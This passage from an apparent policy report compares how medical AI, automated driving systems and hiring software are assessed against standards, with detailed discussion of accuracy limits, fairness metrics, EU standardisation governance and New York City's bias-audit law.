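The limits therefore vary. AEYE-DS, a competing product that the FDA cleared in 2022, had to exceed 82 percent for sensitivity and 87 percent for specificity, according to Innolitics. It achieved 93 and 91 percent in a study of 531 people. A product with 83 percent sensitivity and 88 percent specificity would have met AEYE's limits but not IDx's, while one with 86 and 84 percent would have met only IDx's. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since IDx's limits put more weight on finding disease and AEYE's on avoiding unnecessary referrals. But a clinic that learns only that both products met their acceptance criteria will not know that the criteria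 differed.

FDA's public *Total Product Life Cycle* database also lists a product in this class from a third company, Eyenuk. A single trial thus started a small industry, although no standards committee had written anything about retinal screening.

### Changing the software afterwards

IDx, later renamed Digital Diagnostics, needed a new clearance for each of two updates to IDx-DR. The FDA's review took 181 days for the update cleared in June 2021 and 269 days for the one cleared in June 2022, according to the 510k Database.

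The company did not have to repeat the trial for the 2022 update. It ran the new version on images from the original participants and measured a sensitivity of 87.7 percent and a specificity of 90.1 percent, according to Innolitics. The acceptance criterion this time was substantial equivalence to the previous version. This criterion allows small losses to add up, in addition to the usual risk of reusing test images. If each of five updates loses one percentage point and each loss looks too small to matter, the fifth update is five points worse than the version in the trial.

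In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA a way to reduce repeat reviews by writing *predetermined change control plans* into law. The manufacturer submits such a plan with its device. According to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan for AI software should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, provided each new version passes the tests in the plan.

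A screening company might, for instance, plan to add a second camera and commit to releasing that version only if it reaches stated limits on images from 500 new patients. The FDA would then have assessed the test, not the finished software. This suits AI well because the delay comes before the change. It works only if the company can foresee the change and the limits are precise enough for the company to apply without asking the agency. The two updates to IDx-DR predate the law and had no such plan.

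### Standards for medical AI

The FDA's list of recognised standards helps manufacturers with other parts of a submission. It includes ISO 14971 on risk management and IEC 62304 on software development. The FDA also runs a scheme in which accredited laboratories test devices against certain recognised standards for basic electrical safety and the biological safety of materials. A manufacturer cannot use either the list or the scheme to show that an algorithm finds enough diseased retinas, and must supply clinical evidence for that.

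International committees are now writing test standards for medical AI. IEC 63450 will cover the testing of AI components in medical devices, both *locked* models, which do not change in use, and models that learn under the manufacturer's control. An annex deals with models that keep learning in the field, according to DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The comment period on an earlier draft closed in November 2024, according to IEC's document of the same title. By the summer of 2026 the text had become a committee draft for vote, and DIN gives 24 September as the end of the German enquiry.

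A more specific draft, IEC's *Artificial Intelligence enabled Medical Devices* (2025), gives methods for testing algorithms that analyse lung images. Its European enquiry closed in December 2025, and publication is due in April 2027. The hospital with the X-ray software needs this kind of sector standard, although with test methods alone it would still have to choose a limit. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), which is already available, is a provisional specification on managing data, so it mainly concerns how organisations work.

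More than eight years after the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the general standard for testing such devices was still a draft. The agency managed without one because it has its own clinicians and statisticians, and because specialists can check the outcome of screening for a single disease. Assessors of recruitment software have no equivalent of the reading centre to check results against.

### A numerical model of a careful driver

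UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-like roads while the driver does something else. The driver must take over when prompted. A forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the regulation in June 2020. The original version limited the systems to passenger cars and 60 kilometres per hour. Later amendments raised the speed limit to 130 kilometres per hour.

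The assessment covers a type of vehicle with a particular system. A manufacturer applies to a national approval authority, which normally has a specialised testing organisation do the technical work. Other countries that apply the regulation then accept the approval. According to the table of contents of an amended version of the regulation from UNECE, the main parts of the assessment include guidance on critical traffic situations, an audit of the manufacturer's safety work, and specifications for track tests.

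Some requirements are simple numbers. The text in Lexploria, a legal database, sets a minimum distance to the car in front for each speed. At 60 kilometres per hour the minimum is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, and the gap may never be less than 2 metres.

Cut-ins, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead, need more than a table. The regulation requires the automated car to avoid a collision if the other car keeps its speed, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and if there is enough room when it enters the lane. Engineers express the room as *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, *v*, in metres per second. The car must avoid the collision whenever

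time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

The formula describes a car that takes 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It gains 0.35*v* metres on the other car while reacting and another *v*² / (2 × 6) metres while braking to the same speed. Dividing the total by *v* gives the formula. If the automated car is driving at 60 kilometres per hour and the other at 30, *v* is 8.33 metres per second and the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres.

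In situations that these rules do not cover, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". That phrase is as open to interpretation as "appropriately accurate", but an annex provides a numerical model as guidance. In the cut-in version, the model driver starts to assess the danger when the other car has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Deceleration then rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

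An assessor can calculate which crashes this driver could have avoided. With the same two speeds, the model driver gains 9.6 metres on the other car before braking, 4.5 metres while the braking force builds up, and 2.4 metres under full braking, a total of 16.5 metres. If the gap was 20 metres when the other car began to drift over, the model driver would have avoided the crash, so the automated system should too. If the gap was 10 metres, the crash counts as unavoidable under the model, and the system can only make it less severe.

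Two assessors with the same data will get the same answer from this calculation, but it is less certain that the model represents a careful driver. The amended regulation also contains a second model, and researchers have simulated how both would have responded in 38 real near-crashes after cut-ins. The models behaved rather differently from the people involved, and one generally braked later than they had. The first model's driver also either does nothing or brakes hard, whereas a careful person who sees a car edging over often eases off the accelerator first. A system could therefore match the model and still drive less carefully than many people do.

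Governments and industry negotiated these numbers, so manufacturers had a say in the limits, but none could set its own. The committee papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* show that in January 2020 Japan proposed performance thresholds for the cut-in test, and associations of carmakers and suppliers commented on the proposed deceleration limits. The European Commission's research centre commented on the tests. In July 2021, when the forum was preparing amendments, the same industry associations submitted a paper on their concerns about the proposed performance model, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

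After a software update, the manufacturer has to determine whether the change affects anything the approval covers. If it does, the authority must extend the approval or issue a new one. A separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 156, requires manufacturers to have an audited process for managing updates.

### Rules for cars without a driver

A system that drives anywhere with nobody ready to take over encounters far more situations than motorway cut-ins. The UNECE forum adopted rules for such systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

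The forum adopted two texts because countries regulate cars in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A parallel Global Technical Regulation is open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It takes effect only when a country puts it into its own law (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

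The date is uncertain, but Regulation No. 185 seems more likely to take effect in January 2027 than in late July 2026. Under the underlying treaty, governments normally have six months to object to a new regulation, and Regulation No. 157 took seven months to enter into force. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) and Autonomous Vehicle International both gave late July, about a month after adoption, as the expected date.

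The content differs greatly from that of Regulation No. 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service. A manufacturer has to set up the management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and use the results to argue that the driving system can safely perform the whole driving task. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer has to monitor them and report safety problems, according to the summary of the global text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

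A fixed list of tests could not cover everything that happens on city streets, and measuring overall safety before approval is impractical. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A manufacturer with thousands of vehicles in service can cover that distance in a few years, which is a good reason to include monitoring in the regime.

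Verdicts on a safety case are hard to repeat, which matters more here because countries applying the regulation are supposed to recognise each other's approvals. The drafting group has been preparing a guidance document with explanations and examples, including a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible. GlobalAutoRegs notes that this document creates no new obligations, so it can make authorities' verdicts more consistent only if they choose to follow it.

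The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but it regards them as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology. That is fair, because the rules require manufacturers to make a convincing case but contain few numbers specifying how safe the result must be.

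### Which came first

| | Cryptographic modules | Retinal screening | Automated lane keeping | Driverless vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A module in a particular version and environment | Software with specified cameras and patients | A vehicle type with its lane-keeping system | A vehicle type with its driving system, and the manufacturer's safety management |
| Requirements | ISO/IEC 19790, with NIST's amendments | FDA special controls | UN Regulation No. 157 | UN Regulation No. 185 or the parallel global text |
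| Test method | ISO/IEC 24759, step by step | A clinical study that the manufacturer designs within the controls | Track tests, calculations and an audit | Simulation, track and road tests that support a safety case |
| Limit | Mostly yes-or-no conditions | Fixed for each product before its study | Numbers in the regulation, with a driver model as guidance | Mostly in the manufacturer's safety case |
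| Assessor | Accredited laboratory, then government reviewers | FDA | National approval authority and its testing organisation | The same under Regulation No. 185; national law decides elsewhere |
| After a change | New validation, with a faster route for security fixes | New clearance, unless an authorised plan covers the change | Extended approval if the change affects it | Continued monitoring, and extended approval if the change affects it |

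For encryption, the standard preceded the assessments. NIST published FIPS 140-1 in 1994, and the validation programme began the following year. The international standards came later. ISO/IEC 19790 builds on earlier versions of FIPS 140, and ISO/IEC 24759 builds on the test steps that NIST had written for American laboratories. NIST adopted the international versions in 2019. Assessors could start with a national document and improve it for years before an international committee took it up.

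Regulation of medical AI developed in the opposite order. The FDA assessed one product on its own evidence, used what it learned to set controls for the whole class, and left test standards to committees that are still working on them. This took less preparation, but each manufacturer has had to negotiate limits and design a study, and buyers have had to compare products that met different criteria.

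Automated driving has followed both paths. The UN forum was able to write the limits for lane keeping before any authority approved a system under them because the task was narrow. By the time it adopted rules for driverless vehicles, companies in the United States had been carrying passengers in driverless taxis for more than five years under state rules and permits. The drafters could learn from those vehicles, but their rules also had to fit several quite different designs.

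Even without a standard, a company could set the limit before seeing the result. IDx had no standard for retinal screening, but it committed to 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity before examining the first patient, so a sensitivity of 80 percent would have been a clear failure. This safeguard needed only one company and one agency, whereas a standard would have set a limit for later companies as well.

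## Who decides what level is good enough

IDx proposed the accuracy limits for its own eye-screening software, and governments negotiated the limits for automated lane keeping. The European drafts for AI mostly leave the choice to the provider. Judging whether that is sensible requires separating the question of how to measure a property from the question of what level of it to accept.

### Measuring and accepting

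Suppose the maker of the hospital's X-ray software can deliver it with either of two settings. The cautious setting puts 95 percent of urgent images and 30 percent of non-urgent ones in the urgent pile. The selective setting puts 85 percent of urgent images and 8 percent of non-urgent ones there. In a hospital with 40 urgent and 360 non-urgent images a day, the cautious setting delays 2 urgent patients and raises 108 false alarms, while the selective setting delays 6 and raises about 29. The cautious setting therefore catches 4 more urgent cases a day but raises 79 more false alarms, or about 20 for each additional case caught.

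Competent laboratories could agree on all of these figures, but no measurement can determine whether catching one more urgent case is worth 20 false alarms. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how many radiologists are on duty and how much harm a delay does. It also depends on how to weigh a patient with a collapsed lung against all the others who wait longer. Engineers and statisticians have no special authority on that last point, and the patients who bear the consequences neither write the standard nor buy the software.

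### Why general standards leave the limits open

No single accuracy limit suits every sector, so the general drafts leave limits open. Another reason, according to Bisconti and Galisai, is that AI is usually a component of something larger. If software predicts when a machine will break down, the harm from a wrong prediction depends on how maintenance staff respond to warnings and whether false alarms have led them to ignore the software. The right limit can therefore differ between two factories that use the same product.

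Under the two-layer proposal, the general standard would supply the tests and mark where a *sector profile* can set its own limits. A clinical profile might set a minimum accuracy, state how common the disease is assumed to be, and require the software's confidence estimates to be reliable in every demographic group. A railway profile could use the same tests with different limits, and laboratories could use the same tools for both.

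An assessor would then have to combine evidence from both layers. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the sector authority and the digital technology authority may each assume the other is checking something, and recommend training staff in both fields. Where nobody yet knows the right limit, they suggest releasing a system in stages and monitoring it closely. This is reasonable if early mistakes can be corrected, but somebody still has to decide how much harm in the first stage would stop the second.

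The proposal suits medicine well, because medicine already has clinicians, regulators and methods for judging whether a treatment is worth its cost. Recruitment has much less of this. Employers, software companies and job applicants want different things, and employers rarely find out how well the people they rejected would have done the job. A recruitment profile would give the limits a place in the system of standards, but it would still need someone with the authority to choose them.

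### When the provider sets the pass mark

Until sector profiles exist, each provider can choose its own pass mark. A low mark saves the provider money, and other people suffer most of the resulting errors.

Supporters of letting providers decide what level is good enough argue that the provider knows the product best and has to declare its accuracy, so customers can compare products. That may be enough for a hospital with its own specialists, but it does little for a job applicant, who cannot choose which software an employer uses and may never see the declared figures.

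*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief published shortly after the Act's adoption in 2024 by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It still expects general requirements that make the provider's choices "demonstrably appropriate and effective". A standard should state the criteria for choosing between measures, thresholds and benchmarks, and the evidence a provider must keep. The brief takes a similar approach to human oversight, where a standard need not list every possible measure but should say how to select and test one.

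The JRC also wants the standards to focus on products and on risks to individuals. It thinks existing international standards tend instead to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI. A document with only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, and it says a long list of abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive". The standards should also work for high-risk systems built on general-purpose models, which many older standards do not address.

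These expectations are hard to satisfy together, since the more sectors a requirement has to fit, the less it can prescribe. Much depends on how demanding the criteria for choosing a limit are. A standard could require the X-ray company to compare its limit with the performance of radiologists and competing products, and to calculate how many patients the remaining errors would delay each year. A company that wanted to accept 80 percent when its competitors reach 95 would have to explain why in writing. If the standard only required the company to choose an "appropriate" limit and record its reasons, almost any explanation would be acceptable.

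### Why fairness is harder

So far, experts have chosen the measure and somebody else has chosen the limit. But choosing a measure of fairness is already a choice about values.

Suppose recruitment software shortlists people for a job, and 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants are suitable. In group B, 20 are, perhaps because fewer people in that group had access to the relevant training. In group A, the software shortlists 80 percent of suitable applicants and 20 percent of unsuitable ones. The table compares two ways of treating group B.

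| | Group A | Group B with equal error rates | Group B with equal predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Share of suitable applicants shortlisted | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable (predictive value) | 80% | 50% | 80% |
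| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50% | 32% | 20% |

If the error rates are equal, half of group B's shortlisted applicants are unsuitable, compared with a fifth of group A's. Interviewers may learn to distrust group B's shortlisted applicants. If the predictive value is equal, an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

No adjustment gets rid of the conflict. If *p* is the share of suitable people in a group, *TPR* the share of them whom the software shortlists, *FPR* the share of unsuitable people whom it shortlists, and *PPV* the predictive value, then

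FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percent, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 percent, for group B. If *p* differs between the groups but *TPR* and *PPV* are equal, *FPR* must differ, except in special cases such as software that never shortlists an unsuitable person. Keeping *FPR* at 20 percent and *PPV* at 80 percent in group B would require shortlisting 64 suitable people, but the group has only 20.

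In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They found that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, it had rated about 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, but only about 23 percent of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant much the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Both sides had largely accurate figures but used different definitions of fairness. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, soon published proofs that such definitions generally conflict.

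Some people would reject both definitions and ask for equal shares of applicants on the shortlist. They have a good argument if the data on who is "suitable" come from managers who underrated group B, because the other two measures rely on those ratings being correct. But if the ratings are correct, shortlisting 50 people from group B means inviting at least 30 who cannot do the job.

A provider that can choose its own fairness measure can pick the one that makes its product look best. Meding (2025) calls this "fairness hacking" in *It's complicated*, a comparison of fairness measures with EU law. The provider can also choose to compare groups that hide a disparity. For example, software might shortlist 50 percent of young women and 50 percent of older men, but only 30 percent of older women and 30 percent of young men. If the four groups are the same size, the overall rate is 40 percent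 for women, men, younger people and older people, so separate tests by sex and by age would show no disparity.

### What the law and the draft standard say

EU law does not name a measure for settling this. As Meding explains, it distinguishes *direct discrimination* from *indirect discrimination*. Direct discrimination means treating somebody less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, and it does not require intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing a legitimate aim and appropriate means, which courts decide case by case. It remains open whether the EU's Court of Justice treats discrimination against people with a combination of protected characteristics, such as older women, as a distinct form.

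These rules fit poorly with a fixed pass mark. Software with equal predictive value might put group B at a disadvantage that the employer has to justify. An employer who set a lower threshold for group B to equalise the error rates might be treating applicants with the same score differently because of their group, which could amount to direct discrimination against group A. Anyone who writes a single fairness measure into a standard would therefore be taking a position on a legal question as well as a moral one.

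Testing is difficult even with a chosen fairness measure, because European employers often have no records of applicants' ethnic origin or disability. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law, has separate sections on gaps in the data and on matching fairness measures with their legal foundations.

CEN and CENELEC's draft on bias is prEN 18283, of which the German standards body lists a version from November 2026. According to its scope in *Artificial Intelligence*, it covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, whether the bias comes from data or from the design of the algorithm. This includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", in the context of the AI Act. (The deployer is the organisation that uses the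 system, such as the employer.)

This wording endorses no single definition of fairness and leaves much of the choice to the companies that make and use the software. Job applicants have no part in writing the specification. A vendor and an employer who specified equal predictive value could regard the difference between 20 and 5 percent in the table as wanted, or at least tolerable. The reference to the AI Act presumably stops them from defining unlawful discrimination as acceptable, but the Act does not define bias.

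A standard could reduce the room for fairness hacking without choosing one measure of fairness over the others. It could require every provider to report both error rates, the predictive value and the share of people selected, for each group and for important combinations of groups. Regulators and courts would then see all the figures and could apply the law to them. The assessor could confirm that the figures were right, but would still have no basis for calling them fair.

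### The dispute over legitimacy

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making under the proposed law would take place in private standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, which had little experience with fundamental rights. These bodies know how to make a plug safe, but experts agree far less about what counts as unfair than about what counts as an electric shock.

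According to Davis and Schmidt (2025) in *Standardised bias?*, a committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer the moral questions itself. But if it waits for interested parties to agree, it may wait forever, because their interests diverge and experts have not settled how to detect and correct bias. They also see a risk that the committee will write something too vague to help providers, or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. They think the documents on bias and data that CEN and CENELEC had already published avoid the question of what bias is.

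In a doctoral thesis, Mélanie Gornet argues that standards bodies have been "playing it safe" by keeping their texts general. Legislators turned general ethical principles into legal requirements and asked standards committees to make them concrete, but the committees are again producing general principles. If so, the committees have less power than some critics fear, and decisions about what level is good enough pass to providers, who are even less accountable to the public.

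Consumer groups want to reform the process rather than abandon it. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for free access to national committees, public funding for groups that represent consumers and other interests, and stronger rights for those groups at European level. These changes would help because an expert who spends years in committee meetings needs an employer willing to pay for the time, which large companies can afford more easily than charities can.

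In a reply to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that putting fundamental rights into product safety law might seem a new challenge. It said that far more organisations and experts on rights were taking part than in work on other product standards, and that it had stressed the need for such expertise in its request to CEN and CENELEC.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission named the children's rights group 5Rights, Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit among the active participants in the standards work. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, and an organisation for small businesses leads the group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. EU grants for standardisation work in all fields average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the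 European Trade Union Confederation. The Commission also argues that industry has to play a central role because it has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards.

The European Commission reviews standards before citing them, and according to ETUC it promised in late 2025 to also assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. These checks can catch a standard that contradicts the law. They are less useful where the law requires only an "appropriate" level, because reviewers then have no legal limit against which to judge the committee's choice, or its decision to leave the choice to providers.

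### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that because harmonised standards are part of EU law, the public should be able to see who writes them. It wanted rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups, including published minutes, balanced membership, and disclosure of experts' affiliations and consultants' clients.

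The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter (Anjinho, 2025), she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones about how to protect safety and fundamental rights. She also asked to inspect the European Commission's documents.

The European Commission rejected the comparison with expert groups in its February 2026 answer. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but a weaker reason for secrecy, since a committee can include people with an interest and still publish who they work for. The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what without consent, unless it is in the official minutes, and working documents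 are not supposed to leave the organisations involved.

Secrecy also makes it hard to settle the argument about industry's influence. The committee's survey of its experts' backgrounds relies on the experts' own descriptions of themselves. A self-described "independent" consultant may have technology companies as clients, which is why the complainants asked for client lists.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that the answer had clarified how the Commission monitors the work, but that important transparency issues remained. The Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards, but not on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting to establish whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from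 the standards bodies.

The inquiry ended on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, concluded that the European Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjects their standards to meaningful review, and is working to involve civil society more. She nevertheless urged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. The Ombudsman published a news release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

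The Ombudsman, an independent investigator, found no fault with the European Commission's supervision, but thought the process should be more open, as Corporate Europe Observatory can point out. An Ombudsman examines how an institution behaves, so the decision does not settle whether committees should be making choices about fundamental rights at all.

### Leaving the limits to public authorities

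Alternatively, committees could write the measurement methods, and an accountable public body could choose the measure and the limit for each sensitive use. The European Commission did this for face matching at the EU's borders.

Fairness has a precedent too, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted for employment tests in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four fifths (80 percent) of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of a disadvantage that the employer has to justify. In the recruitment example, group B's rate is 64 percent of group A's when error rates are equal and 40 percent when predictive value is equal, so the employer would generally have to justify either version.

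The four-fifths rule is crude. It compares only selection rates, and when there are few applicants, a group can fall below the threshold by chance, so it needs a decision rule just as an accuracy limit does. But it gives an assessor a definite figure to check and leaves agencies and courts to justify that figure. Applicants also know which authority chose the figure and can lobby that authority if they think it is wrong.

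Officials would need a long time to set such figures for every use of AI, and they can be as susceptible to lobbying as committees. They could start with the uses where people have the least choice about being judged by an AI system, such as recruitment, credit and welfare benefits, and leave the limits for most other products to sector committees and buyers.

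## Whether standards must come first

Even if public authorities set limits for recruitment, credit and welfare benefits, assessors would have to judge many other AI systems without them. Some people think that this cannot work and that standards must come first. Their argument has three premises:

1. Conformity assessment needs specified requirements.
2. AI laws are too general to serve as specified requirements.
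3. Only shared standards can fill the gap.

If all of this is true, nobody can properly assess an AI system until a committee has written a standard for it.

### How precise a requirement has to be

Conformity assessment, as ISO/IEC defines it, needs specified requirements. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) similarly describes an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines.

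But under the same vocabulary, even "appropriately accurate" is a specified requirement, so Article 15 of the AI Act contains one too. In this broad sense of the term, the premise about laws is false, because a law can state a general requirement as well as a standard can. The premise becomes plausible if the term means a requirement precise enough for two assessors to reach the same verdict. But then it is no longer true by definition that assessment needs specified requirements, because an inspector can still use professional judgement.

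The argument therefore supports only a conclusion about repeatable verdicts. That conclusion still matters, because people who rely on a certificate usually cannot ask how the assessor interpreted the requirement.

Some useful assessments produce no verdict. Verma and colleagues give ProPublica's study of the COMPAS software as an example of an audit, although the journalists reported a disparity without an agreed standard of fairness to apply. Testers who try to get dangerous advice out of a chatbot do not need a pass mark, because each success reveals a fault that the developer can fix. Such work cannot justify a certificate, but it can start years before a standard exists.

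Standards also solve only some of the problems that auditors face. Verma and colleagues list opaque models and poor documentation among these problems, as well as the lack of standard tools and metrics. A standard can supply metrics and require better records in future, but it cannot recreate records that a developer never kept.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Some AI laws are quite specific. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Under rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023), an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

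The law and the department's rules prescribe how auditors measure bias. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The calculations cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

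This is much more definite than the draft European standard on bias, but the law sets no minimum impact ratio. The city could have set one of 0.8 by adopting the four-fifths rule. Instead, DCWP tells employers that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to the results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might well be breaking other laws against discrimination.

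### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how employers responded to the law. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the web pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

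The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one of them needs an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether it needs one. An employer with no report might not use such software, might have decided that the law does not apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

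The published results looked reassuring, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but selective publication may explain much of this. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Its reasons are unknown, but a lawyer could reasonably advise a company not to publish, because a discrimination case can cost far more than the maximum penalty, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

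### How auditors applied the same measure

Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53 percent of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit can contain 20 or more ratios, and because this sample was larger and later.

The auditors calculated the impact ratio in different ways. The ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1. But 54 percent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the basis for comparison. Suppose a tool selects 60 percent of applicants from a very small group, 50 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of black applicants. The impact ratio for black applicants is 0.84 if the auditor excludes the small group and 0.70 if not. If the law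 had set a minimum of 0.8, whether the tool passed would have depended on the auditor.

Auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing data. When an employer has too few records of real applicants, the rules allow test data instead, and 16 percent of the audit reports used it. Some auditors invented applicants and gave them scores from a random number generator. Such scores favour no group except by chance, so the audit would probably show little bias however biased the tool was.

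Even with real applicants, 83 percent of the audits lacked information on some people's sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 20 of the 50 applicants known to belong to a group, a rate of 40 percent, and the most selected group has a rate of 50 percent. The first group's reported impact ratio is then 0.8. If another 30 applicants of unknown race all belonged to that group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 20/80 to 50/80, depending on how many of them the tool selected, and its impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.25. Gerchick and colleagues found that under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios they could check could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

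One auditor declared that tools had "passed", although the law has no pass mark. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

New York City's Local Law 144 weakens the premise that laws are too general for conformity assessment, because lawmakers and an agency prescribed a formula. The UN's lane-keeping rules also weaken it, because they set limits. But New York's formula could not produce repeatable verdicts while employers decided which tools it applied to and auditors chose the comparison group and the data. A standard that left those choices open would not produce repeatable verdicts either.

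### What the official reviews found

The department itself had doubts about its role. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time told the city council that the bias audit had been an "undefined concept" when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to acquire it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found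 one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

At least part of this large disagreement has a simpler explanation than unclear requirements, which is that the department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary by a firm that sells these audits, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. A clearer standard would help with the methods, but checking whether an employer has posted a summary takes only a competent person with enough time.

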